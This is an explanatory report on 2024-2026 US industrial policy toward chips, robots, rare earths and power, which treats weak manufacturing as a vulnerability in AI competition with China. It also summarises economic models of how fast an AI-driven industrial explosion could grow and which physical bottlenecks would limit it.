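# US Policy on Weak Manufacturing as a Vulnerability in AI Competition, 2024 to 2026

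## Why manufacturing came to be seen as a weakness in the AI race

Reindustrialization policy aims to increase the amount and range of goods made in the United States. It predates the current boom in artificial intelligence (AI), and politicians have long justified it by citing factory jobs, the trade deficit and military needs. Between 2024 and 2026, US officials and analysts added the argument that a country can lead in AI models and still lose to China if it cannot build chips, power plants, machines and robots at scale. This argument has motivated or accompanied chip subsidies, tariffs, faster permits, power reforms, minerals deals and proposals for a national robotics strategy.

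At a summit in Paris on February 11, 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said the AI future "will be won by building", and gave reliable power plants and chip factories as examples (The Washington Times, 2025). By October 2026 the concern had extended to the machines inside the factories. In the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), President Trump declared that such imports "threaten to impair the national security". *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026) reports that the stated grounds included weapons production, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, but these goods are also central to the argument about AI.

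Recent federal documents call AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) because Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order keeps the existing legal definition and exempts old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). "SI" in these documents therefore refers to the same technology as "AI" in earlier ones.

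### Takeoff, intelligence explosion, industrial explosion

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress, and later the wider economy, speeds up sharply because AI does the work of improving AI and building things. Nobody has observed a takeoff, and the forecast has two parts that would require very different things from factories.

The intelligence explosion is the stage in which AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Automated researchers find better algorithms, which let the same chips do more research, which in turn yields better algorithms. According to *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, this loop sustains itself until it meets some other limit if doubling research effort at least doubles the quality of the algorithms while the number of chips stays constant. Evidence from past research does not settle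 whether this condition holds, though 80,000 Hours sees a good chance that it does. The main physical requirement at this stage is compute, the capacity to train and run AI, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers.

In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots build more factories and robots, so physical output compounds. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains that this cannot happen today because nobody can manufacture workers. If an economy suddenly doubled its factories, it would have no one to staff the new ones. Today's economy therefore consumes about four-fifths of what it produces and spends most of its investment on replacing worn-out equipment. If AI could do human work at a competitive cost, including controlling robots, workers would become one more industrial product, and output could go back into building more capacity.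 Binder estimates that output would then double roughly every year.

At that pace, a two-year head start means four times the production. Binder expects military power to follow production, since an automated economy would need no workers to build its weapons and few soldiers to use them. He argues that if the United States renounced the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, researchers at the Oxford institute Forethought, consider the related possibility that an authoritarian state might lose the race to human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance.

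This argument depends on an AI takeoff, and Binder himself wrote in August 2026 that current systems were not close to doing everything that human workers do. Most people who call manufacturing a weakness do not rely on a takeoff and have in mind ordinary rivalry over markets, weapons and supply.

### The argument and its premises

Put as a list, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Power in AI rests on physical goods.
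2. The United States makes too few of those goods.
3. China makes more of them.
4. A rival in that position could catch up in AI, or could cut off supply.

Few people dispute that AI depends on physical goods. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, divides the technology behind AI into eight layers, from raw materials and energy through chips, data centers and models to networks, devices and applications. Only the models and applications are software. A shortage of one raw material can hold up many of the other layers. Germanium, for instance, is a by-product of zinc that the world produces in tiny volumes, and China controls about 79% of production. It goes into the cores of fiber-optic cable, and a rack of AI chips can need dozens of times more of that cable than a conventional server rack. A germanium shortage could therefore slow the whole AI build-out,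 even though germanium is a negligible part of the cost of a data center.

The October 2026 proclamation supplies the official evidence for the second premise. Domestic production of robotics and industrial equipment falls short of consumption, according to the summary in EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026). US plants made about $86 billion worth of this equipment in 2024, equal to a little over 1% of the roughly $7.1 trillion in goods that US manufacturers shipped that year, but the rest of manufacturing cannot expand without it. RealClearPolicy's opinion article *We're Losing the AI Product Race. Here's How to Win It* (2025) drew the broadest conclusion, that without competitive manufacturing the country might lose the race in AI software as well as in AI products.

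China's lead in total output, the third premise, is well documented. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, found in *China Now Produces Nearly One-Quarter of Global Output in Advanced Industries* (2026) that China makes nearly a quarter of world output in the most advanced industries and is extending its lead. Some analysts put more weight on how China uses its output. Sunny Cheung, writing for the Wilson Center in *The Deployment Gap*, argues that the United States has innovation but no system for putting robots to work, while Beijing uses state-owned companies as first customers. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* also attributes China's advantage to rapid deployment at scale. A country with plenty of factories could still have this problem if those factories didn't buy robots, so solving it requires customers at least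 as much as production.

The fourth premise combines two dangers, and the evidence is stronger for the second: China's manufacturing could help it catch up in AI, and China could cut off supplies of materials. Beniamino Irdi argues the first in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*. He writes that the United States leads in language models, that China leads in building the base for AI that acts in the physical world, and that whichever side combines the two will gain a structural advantage. So far, however, China's industrial breadth has not given it the chips that frontier models need. Rhodium Group reports that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models three to fourteen months behind, and Chinese developers blame a lack of compute. As for a cut-off, China has already restricted exports of several materials.

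In *Tech Edge* (2026), Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies rejects the ideas that China is unstoppable, that the United States is the unquestioned leader in AI, and that the United States has no manufacturing base. He still concludes that leadership requires the ability to build at speed and scale.

### Industrial scale in figures

China accounted for 29% of world manufacturing output in 2023, almost 12 percentage points more than the United States, according to United Nations data in Voronoi's *China Is the World's Manufacturing Superpower*. World Bank data are nearly the same. *China and Russia cement their grip on global manufacturing* (Aris, 2026) reports that the US share fell from 22% in 2004 to about 17%, while China's more than tripled. US output could still have risen over this period, because a country's share falls whenever output elsewhere grows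 faster. *World Steel in Figures 2026* (worldsteel, 2026) gives the industry association's figures for steel.

| Measure | United States | China | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world manufacturing output | about 17% | 29% | 2023 | UN Statistics Division, in Voronoi |
| Crude steel | 81.9 million tonnes | 960.8 million tonnes | 2025 | worldsteel |
| Data centers that the electricity supply could power, assuming US chips | under 140 GW | 280 GW | 2030, projected | Rhodium Group |
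| Leading-edge processor chips | depends on foreign fabs, above all those of TSMC in Taiwan | 7 nm; TSMC has over 11 times as much capacity below 7 nm | 2026 | Rhodium Group |
| Share of the market for high-bandwidth memory | about 15% | no established supplier | 2026 | Rhodium Group |
| Share of world AI compute | 75% | 15% | April 2025 | Epoch AI, in Rhodium Group |

China makes almost twelve times as much steel as the United States, though its output fell by about 4% between 2024 and 2025 while US output rose by 3%. Steel output is a rough sign of how much heavy construction a country could support if it had to build power plants and factories quickly, but it is a poor guide to strength in AI today.

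China generates more than twice as much electricity a year as the United States, and many of its coal plants run less than half the time, leaving spare power for data centers. But Huawei's main AI system uses about 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing work. The 280 gigawatts (GW) in the electricity row would therefore support only about as much computing with Chinese chips as 110 GW would with Nvidia's. Rhodium Group concludes that China would still have enough power to match total US compute in 2030, if it could make the chips.

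China leads by a wide margin in general industry (the upper rows) but trails in the chips that now limit AI models. The "nm" figures name generations of chip technology, and a smaller number means a newer generation. Export controls have largely held Chinese chip factories (fabs) at 7 nm, while TSMC and Samsung are moving most of their capacity to 2 nm and below. High-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor in an AI accelerator, comes almost entirely from two South Korean companies and the American firm Micron. The case that manufacturing is a US vulnerability is therefore weaker for the next few years of model building than for robots, or for an industrial explosion, where steel, motors and machinery would matter more.

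### Three separate claims about US industry

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that the United States depends on foreign supply, that its total manufacturing output is low, and that it is slow to expand production. Each can be true without the others, and each has a different remedy.

A country is dependent when others control a good it needs. The quantities may be tiny, as with germanium, and a stockpile or a second supplier may be enough to remove the danger. China's chip industry shows that dependence can exist without the other two conditions. Foreign companies still supply roughly three quarters of the chipmaking equipment sold in China, so the industry is vulnerable. But its output is large and growing fast. According to Rhodium Group, its share of world production of older chip types rose from 32% in 2023 to 40% in 2025.

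Low total output can be a weakness even for a country that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. It may make every kind of good it needs, but too little to replace losses in a war or to equip thousands of new factories. A stockpile only postpones this problem, and the lasting remedy is building more plants.

Slow expansion means a long delay between deciding to produce more and doing so. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *How fast could robot production scale up?* that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China and more than two years in most Western countries. The shares and tonnages in the table do not capture this difference. In ordinary times, slow expansion leads to lost money and market share. In an industrial explosion, it would do more damage than either of the other weaknesses, because each generation of factories could be built only after the one before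 it was finished.

The distinction matters for policy because a measure can improve one condition and worsen another. For example, a tariff on imported machine tools, which cut or shape metal into parts, might in time reduce dependence by drawing buyers to domestic makers. But until those makers had enough capacity, the tariff would slow expansion by raising the cost of every new factory that needed the tools.

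### Specialization, trade and the threat of a cut-off

The obvious objection to treating weak manufacturing as a vulnerability is that a country gains by making what it makes best and buying the rest. The AI chip is a product of such trade. Nvidia designs it in the United States, TSMC makes the processor in Taiwan with equipment from suppliers such as ASML of the Netherlands, and most of the memory comes from South Korea. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory chips into a finished AI accelerator. No country in the chain could do all of this alone, but together they are far ahead of China, which is trying to. On this view, the United States does well to put its capital where its lead is greatest. US private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, about 23 times China's, according to Stanford University figures that the German Marshall Fund cites.

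Rhodium Group accepts much of this. It finds that the United States, the other G7 countries, the rest of the European Union and partners such as South Korea, Taiwan and Australia together dominate chips and cloud computing. It also states that the United States could match China's scale only as part of a coalition. This is an argument against national self-sufficiency, but it gives little support to leaving supply to the market, because the same analysis finds that China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials.

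The argument against relying on trade is that a supplier can cut off supply. China introduced export controls on certain rare earths, a group of metals important for strong magnets, in April 2025 and widened them sharply in October, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The October rules would have required a Chinese license for trade between any two countries in magnets, or products containing them, if Chinese dysprosium or terbium made up as little as 0.1% of the content. Nearly all high-performance magnets contain one of these two metals, and China refines almost the entire supply. Buying from an ally would not have avoided the controls, because the ally's factory would have needed a license too. Rhodium Group doubts that China could enforce such a rule everywhere but thinks that selective enforcement might be enough to influence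 other governments. China suspended the rules under a trade truce, but new rare-earth mines outside China take about eight years on average to develop, so the threat will outlast any truce of a few months.

The best evidence of how much damage a cut-off does comes from the one that the United States and its partners imposed on China. Since 2020 they have progressively shut Chinese designers of AI chips out of foreign fabs, and the United States later banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China. The founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly told investors in May 2026 that domestic developers were far from able to train models as large as the biggest American ones. The restrictions clearly hurt, but they left Chinese laboratories months behind rather than years. They also gave Chinese toolmakers a protected market. Sales by the five largest grew by about 36% a year, while their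 foreign rivals' sales in China slipped. This record suggests that a cut-off delays a large industrial country and pushes it to build substitutes. A country with less industry would presumably find substitutes more slowly, so low output and slow expansion would make its dependence worse.

In an industrial explosion, a country might not be able to buy enough machinery abroad, even from a friendly supplier with no embargo in place. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery at the start, and he notes that the machine tools needed to build robots are already scarce. Prices of physical goods would rise before they fell. A country buying such machines abroad would have to compete for them with the seller's own factories.

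### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- November 2024: The Commerce Department completes large awards to TSMC and Intel under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022.
- April 2025: China introduces export controls on certain rare earths.
- July 4, 2025: A budget law raises the tax credit for investment in chip factories from 25% to 35%.
- July 2025: The Defense Department agrees to invest in the rare-earth company MP Materials, with a ten-year price floor and a commitment to buy magnets, a deal that Cheung holds up as a model for robotics.
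- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes its AI Action Plan, which includes faster permits for data centers.
- August 2025: The federal government takes a stake of about 10% in Intel.
- September 2, 2025: The Commerce Department opens an investigation of robot and machinery imports under Section 232, the part of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 that lets the president restrict imports found to threaten national security.
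- October 2025: China widens its rare-earth controls, then suspends the new rules for a year under the trade truce.
- January 2026: The United States places a Section 232 tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips.
- July 28, 2026: The US government bans foreign-made humanoid robots, according to Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026).
- October 28, 2026: Trump orders trade talks on robots and industrial machinery and sets no tariff; officials must report within 180 days, by late April 2027.
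- November 9, 2026: China extends the suspension of its newer rare-earth controls by two months, to January 2027.
- November 24, 2026: News of a second extension follows, to January 27, 2027, for restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, as Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports.

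## Which physical limits would matter during a takeoff

US policymakers designed few of the measures in this timeline with a takeoff in mind. Judging how well they would work in one requires identifying a physical bottleneck, meaning a material or piece of equipment whose scarcity limits the speed of the whole build-out. Relieving any other shortage may save money but does not speed up the build-out.

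Researchers estimate what would run short by assuming that AI can do human work and then calculating how fast physical production could grow.

### From AI-directed workers to robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), divide an industrial explosion into three stages: AI-directed human labor, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology. They call their work a rough research note and put limited confidence in its numbers. They expect the industrial explosion to start after the intelligence explosion, because office tasks are easier to automate than physical ones and leave more data to learn from. They also expect it to be slower, because a company can run millions of copies of a powerful model as soon as training ends but would need years to build millions of robots, even with a perfect design.

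In the stage of AI-directed labor, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could advise each of them in real time, improve the processes of whole factories and coordinate large projects. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output would rise roughly tenfold. They multiply a factor of about 2 from bringing ordinary workers closer to the standard of the best, about 3 from running every firm as well as the top firms, and about another 2 from moving office workers into manual jobs. A summary of *The Industrial Explosion* gives a timeline of a few years for this increase.

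Forethought's factor of 3 for better-run firms is doubtful. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder finds that a plant at the 90th percentile makes roughly 50% more per unit of input than the average plant in its industry. He attributes only about a third of the spread between strong and weak plants to things AI could plausibly fix, such as poor management. Forethought compares firms and Binder compares plants, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but Binder's suggest a gain well below threefold.

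Tenfold output would also take roughly ten times the steel and electricity, and better instructions to workers would save only part of that. The estimate makes more sense as the level of output up to which labor would no longer be the main limit. Materials, power and equipment would probably run short well before output reached that level.

In the autonomous robot factory stage, robots do all physical work, including making more robots. The natural measure of speed is the doubling time, which is how long a quantity such as output or the number of robots takes to double. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that with today's physical technology and plentiful AI labor, doubling would take about one year.

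Davidson and Hadshar reach that figure in two ways. US manufacturers in 2022 held physical capital worth about twice the value they added that year, so on a naive view factories could reproduce themselves in two years. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this because AI might run the same equipment two to four times as productively. They also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's pace, would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that made it, and a robot population that keeps doubling needs new factories built quickly. Allowing for this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human engineers and managers lowers it to about one year.

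After that, growth would speed up as experience made robots cheaper to build. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before the growth rate itself doubles. The final stage, in which tiny machines build things at the atomic scale, might bring doubling times of days or weeks. The evidence for this is an analogy with animals (fruit fly populations can double in days, rat populations in about six weeks). Nothing in current US industrial policy is relevant to this final stage.

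### How Binder calculates the growth rate

Forethought's estimate treats robots and factories as a single stock of capital, so it cannot show which goods would run short. Binder's method can, because it tracks about 400 industries separately.

It uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. An entry might give how many dollars of electricity go into a dollar of aluminum. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry holds. The Census Bureau runs the underlying survey every five years, and the most recent detailed tables cover 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and Binder points out that in 1945 Leontief projected US steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. But an economy run by robots would differ from today's far more than 1950 differed from 1945.

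From the tables Binder computes the von Neumann growth rate, named after the mathematician John von Neumann. This is the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. In a slightly simplified form, the condition is:

(I − A)x = (g + δ)Kx

- x is the list of what each industry produces in a year, in dollars.
- A is the table of inputs that production uses up. Its entry in row i and column j is the dollars of good i that industry j consumes for each dollar of its own output.
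- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x as it is. (I − A)x is therefore what remains of each good after all the industries have taken their inputs.
- K is the table of equipment and buildings. Its entry in row i and column j is the dollars of capital good i that industry j must hold for each dollar of yearly output.
- δ is the share of that capital that wears out each year.
- g is the growth rate per year.

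The left side of the equation is the economy's surplus, and the right side is what the economy must spend on capital to grow at rate g and replace what wears out. The capital that industries need is proportional to their output, a standard assumption that Watkins also makes in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis*. Binder refines the condition by giving each type of asset its own rate of wear, because trucks wear out faster than buildings. He sets household consumption and foreign trade to zero. The equation then has one relevant solution, which gives the maximum growth rate and the only mix of industries that can sustain it.

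Suppose, for example, that an economy has a single industry. Each unit of yearly output uses up 0.5 units of inputs and requires 0.6 units of capital, and 8% of the capital wears out each year. The condition becomes 1 − 0.5 = (g + 0.08) × 0.6, so g = 0.5/0.6 − 0.08, or about 0.75. The doubling time is ln(2)/g = 0.693/0.75 years, or about 11 months.

In the same example, if production needed twice as much capital (1.2 units instead of 0.6), g would fall to about 0.34 and the doubling time would rise to two years. Growth would slow by the same amount if people consumed half of the surplus. Slow construction also reduces growth. If capital takes L years to start working, the economy has to set aside the output for it L years early, when the economy is smaller by a factor of e^(gL). The condition becomes 0.5 = (g + 0.08) × 0.6 × e^(gL). A one-year wait lengthens the doubling time from 11 months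 to about 18, and a two-year wait lengthens it to about two years, roughly the same effect as doubling the capital needed.

### Results and assumptions

The real calculation replaces workers with robots and computer chips, which the economy also has to produce. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* prices a robot body at $30,000. For the chips, Binder uses researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate that about a thousand trillion operations per second would match a human brain. At that rate, a server costing $425,000, including its share of the data center, replaces more than a hundred workers.

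The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times, in months. The column with mining costs and lags assumes that mining and fossil fuels require twice as much capital as today, that equipment takes a month to enter service and that structures take an average of six months. The last column also assumes that people consume part of the output.

| How hard plants run | Free labor | Robots and compute at central cost | At ten times that cost | Central cost, with mining costs and lags | Also with consumption |
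|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 14 | 15 | 25 | 18 | 36 |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 11 | 12 | 20 | 15 | 28 |
| Emergency: around the clock, with normal downtime | 10 | 11 | 18 | 14 | 26 |
| Every hour of the week, no downtime | 6 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 15 |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the bottom two rows. Robots could work through the night and do maintenance faster than human crews, but machines would still need to cool and cutting tools would still wear out.

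The cost of replacing workers makes little difference, because robots and data centers together make up only about 2% of this economy's output. But the tenfold case, the highest in Binder's table, offers limited reassurance. Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude, so the true compute requirement could be a hundred times the central figure.

Construction time matters more. With plants on the emergency schedule, an average wait of six months for structures cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.68 a year, and an average wait of two years cuts it to 0.49. The average wait is about half the construction time, since the last materials go in just before the plant opens. A two-year project therefore has an average wait of about one year, which gives a growth rate of 0.60.

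Metal depletion would force mining companies to dig poorer ores, but Binder estimates that this would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a bigger problem. Building enough capital to make the economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves, and if oil and gas required five times as much capital to extract, the growth rate would fall to 0.58.

Coal could last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate, so Binder also models an all-electric economy without fossil fuels. With costs projected for 2030, the growth rate is 0.50 if nuclear plants supply all the power and 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage do. The economy would then double in about 17 or 18 months, respectively, before any construction lags. In the table, doubled mining costs stand in for the switch to clean power, but they lower the rate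 only to 0.70. The columns with mining costs are therefore too optimistic for an economy that gives up fossil fuels, especially as four hours of storage would not get a solar grid through the night.

Other changes would shorten the doubling time. The results above assume production methods from 2017, which companies chose when labor was expensive. In the third part of the series, Binder models an economy that removes offices and other things only human workers need, improves weak plants, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and returns to labor-intensive methods where they save capital. A steel mill in 1947 employed more people than a modern one but used less machinery per ton of steel, and robots could supply the extra labor cheaply. With these changes, the modeled doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

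For that faster estimate, *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes all regulatory delay from its AI scenario. It also excludes the multiyear backlogs for turbines and transformers, on the grounds that they reflect time spent in a queue rather than time needed to build the equipment. This is reasonable for calculating a long-run maximum, but the fastest results assume that permitting reform and new equipment plants have already removed delays that policymakers still face.

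### Which industries would have to grow most

An economy growing at its maximum rate would have a very different mix of industries from today's. The table ranks the main industries in Binder's calculation by how many times larger their share of output would have to become.

| Industry | Multiple | Share now | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 16 | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 11 | 0.6% | 6.7% |
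| Fabricated metals | 6.4 | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 5.8 | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction | 4.1 | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Motor vehicles | 3.4 | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robot manufacturing | – | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | – | 0.5% |

Binder warns against taking the shares literally because prices would change so much during the shift. The multiples are more useful, and they point to machinery and metals as the limits.

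To identify bottlenecks, the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares industries by payback time rather than share of output, since a big industry may still be easy to expand. Payback time is how long the capital in an industry takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything its suppliers need. In an economy that ran on solar panels, electricity would be by far the biggest bottleneck, with a payback time of about 1.6 years, compared with about a month for machine tools, about three weeks for steel and about ten days for compute.

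Cheap energy would not remove the limits altogether. When Binder makes energy free in a version of the model that uses current technology, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Machine tools, steel and other capital goods then limit growth.

### Getting there from today's economy

The analysis so far assumes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* examines how long the United States would take to reach that mix. Binder uses a coarser model with 71 industries, in which a planner decides where to invest without letting anyone's consumption fall.

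Machinery and metals double within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth would require. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the important industries, because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves little slack to redirect, and because power plants need a lot of capital per unit of output. If plants run as they do today and there are no construction lags, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 1.9 years to double again.

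If all plants ran around the clock, those times would fall to 2.4 and 1.4 years. But this still assumes that new capital starts working immediately. When Binder adds a half-year lag and assumes people consume half of total output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the next 2.3. His shorter article rounds these to about four years and then two. With a one-year lag and a 30% savings rate, the first doubling would take almost seven years. Saving more than about 70% of output would not help, because the industries that make capital goods could not expand any faster.

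In the same model, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth. Binder checked the early part of this path against Epoch AI's separate study of humanoid robot parts, which found that production of 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 was plausible if demand surged. The two estimates are broadly comparable, though neither has been tested.

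A simpler calculation shows what a country's starting capacity does. Suppose investors put a fraction f of national output into an automated sector every year, and that sector reinvests everything it makes and grows at rate g. Let r be the ratio of capital to yearly output. The automated sector then becomes as large as the rest of the economy after T years, where:

T = (1/g) × ln(1 + gr/f)

The investment share f appears only inside the logarithm, so even large changes in it have modest effects. Binder finds that investing 13% of GDP, about what Americans now spend on structures, equipment and housing, would double total output in about five years, while investing 0.1% would double it in about twelve. Cutting investment by a factor of 130 therefore delays the doubling by about seven years and does not change the long-run growth rate.

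In Binder's model, an industrial policy that added steel mills or fabs before the expansion began would make it happen earlier but would not raise its long-run growth rate. That rate depends on how much capital production needs, how long things take to build, how many hours plants run and how much of the output people reinvest. Binder expects fairly similar rates in all industrial countries because they use similar methods, and his results for other advanced economies support this. If he is right, China's larger industry gives it a lead measured in years, which could still decide a contest over military power.

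### Turning a capacity gap into doublings

If one country has R times the capacity of another, the second must double its capacity log2 R times to reach the first's present level. Closing a threefold gap takes about 1.6 doublings, which would take about 19 months if capacity doubled every year and a little over three years if it doubled every two years. China's nearly twelvefold lead in crude steel is about three and a half doublings.

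A country with a third of its rival's output would have to grow faster than the rival to catch up, because the rival keeps growing too. If both doubled their output every year, the ratio would stay at three to one. If the smaller country doubled every year and its rival every two years, the smaller country would gain half a doubling each year and close the gap in about 3.2 years.

The same arithmetic applies to policies. A program that raised starting capacity by 20% would add log2 1.2, or about 0.26, doublings. That is equivalent to about three months of growth when output doubles every year, but about a year for electricity, where the first doubling takes four years. When output doubles every year, starting a year late does as much harm as losing half of the initial capacity, and few subsidy programs are large enough to make up for that.

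These conversions work only for goods that constrain the rest of the economy. A threefold lead in something a country can double within months, as the United States does with machinery in Binder's transition, amounts to very little time. A threefold lead in electricity would amount to several years.

### Would leading-edge chips be the bottleneck?

Chips look like a minor item in Binder's results. Data centers make up 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, and compute has one of the shortest payback times. The treatment of chips is the weakest part of the model for anyone who thinks chip production would set the pace of a takeoff.

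*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that chip production would be a bottleneck. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do.) The paper accepts that AI might make chip engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster and could quickly train technicians to repair equipment in chip factories. But leading-edge factories also need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on a chip. ASML makes about 65 of these a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months, and depends on specialized suppliers that have their own limits. The argument leaves out humanoid robots, so it applies mainly to the stage when people still do the physical work.

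Commenting as djbinder, Binder answered a similar worry from a reader. He wrote that chipmaking is only a small part of the capital an automated economy would need, even on pessimistic cost assumptions, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by building a larger chip industry. He added that he had not looked into this in detail and might have missed a bottleneck inside one of the model's broader industries. He also accepted that the drag could be strong if AI needed a thousand times as much compute as he assumed.

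The two arguments are mostly about different periods. Binder's comment concerns an economy that has already reorganized for fast growth, and such an economy would plausibly have built enough lithography machines. The early years of a takeoff would depend on the machines and fabs that already existed. A small share of total cost is also poor evidence that a good won't run short, as germanium shows, and industry-wide averages can easily hide such a shortage. In the fourth part of his series, Binder himself says that robots and chips might be more constraining than energy or raw materials, because their supply chains are much longer.

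Chips are likely to be the tightest limit during the intelligence explosion, and probably at the start of the industrial explosion too. After several doublings, electricity and heavy machinery seem more likely to limit growth.

*Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argues that most of the benefit of AI goes to whoever uses it, so moving chip production to the United States would not create a lasting advantage. The argument is good as long as chips can cross borders freely, but much weaker if a war or an embargo stops them, which is the case that worries US officials most.

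### What if automation is incomplete?

Binder assumes full automation and does not try to show that it will happen. He argues that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that this is "a claim about technology rather than economics". In *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) fairly criticizes Binder for showing that an industrial explosion is possible but saying very little about how likely it is.

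The main economic objection concerns tasks that remain with people. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that these "weak links" would limit a growth explosion. They estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people, so most of the benefit of automation comes from moving tasks from people to machines. But in their model, tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so a factory with unlimited welding robots and too few inspectors can ship only as much as the inspectors approve.

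Binder replies that he is measuring physical output, not GDP. Babysitting and singing may stay human and become very expensive, which would hold down GDP growth, but factories could keep multiplying. He adds that workers who lose their jobs to machines could move into the remaining tasks. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers.

A twentyfold increase is about 4.3 doublings, which would be enough to transform the balance of industrial power. But the number of doublings depends heavily on the share of work that people still have to do. If that share were a quarter, there would be room for only two. The reply also relies on displaced workers being able to do the remaining jobs, and retraining an accountant as a high-voltage electrician takes years. Weak links outside industry seem to matter little to Binder's case, but one in the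 supply chain for power plants or machine tools could seriously weaken it.

Growth theory gives some support to both sides. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that standard models predict accelerating growth if machines can replace labor, because all the main inputs to production can then grow along with the economy, and the larger scale brings more innovation. The paper calls this evidence strong but not conclusive, since other bottlenecks may also have shaped past growth rates.

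### The limits to test policies against

Together, these estimates suggest six limits that a US policy would have to relieve if it were to matter in a takeoff.

- Chips. These limit the intelligence explosion directly. More fabs help only if they also get enough lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, since a shortage of any one of these holds up finished AI accelerators.
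- Electricity. Data centers need it from the beginning and factories need it later. It is the slowest major industry to expand in Binder's transition, so capacity that exists before a takeoff is worth more here than almost anywhere else.
- Machine tools and robots. Machinery would need to grow from about 1% of output to 17%. The ability to make the machines that make robots matters more than the ability to assemble robots from imported parts.
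- Metals and minerals. There is enough in the ground for several doublings. Copper mining would need about 1.4 times as much capital per ton in an economy twice today's size, and aluminum can replace copper in most electrical uses. The rare earth dysprosium is harder to replace, since ferrite magnets, which do without it, store only about a tenth as much energy. Binder's model has no foreign trade and therefore no embargoes, so it misses the more immediate problem of who controls the refineries.
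- Skilled labor. Electricians, construction crews and fab technicians would be scarce while AI directs human workers. The shortage would ease as robots took over, but it could delay the power plants and factories needed to build those robots.
- Speed of construction. This affects everything else on the list. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks that robot crews working around the clock could bring that down to between three and six months, provided that permits and equipment arrive in time.

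## Subsidies, tax credits and government stakes for chip factories

President Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022, a few months before the AI boom began. Members of Congress had worried about pandemic chip shortages, the supply of weapons and competition with China. The US share of world chip fabrication capacity had fallen from about 37% in 1990 to roughly 10% in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). The act provided $39 billion to help companies build fabs and related plants. It also created a tax credit that now covers more of the cost of a typical large fab than the grants do.

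### How the support reaches a fab

The Commerce Department pays most of the $39 billion as direct funding, which works like a grant. It took applications for commercial fabs from February 2023 to June 2024. If a proposal looked likely to succeed, the department signed a preliminary memorandum of terms, examined the plans in detail and negotiated a final contract. The company builds with its own or borrowed money, and the department reimburses the company as it completes agreed milestones. Those milestones run from November 2024 to October 2033, and a company that stops building loses the rest of its award. Recipients of more than $150 million must share profits with the government if a project earns well above their forecasts.

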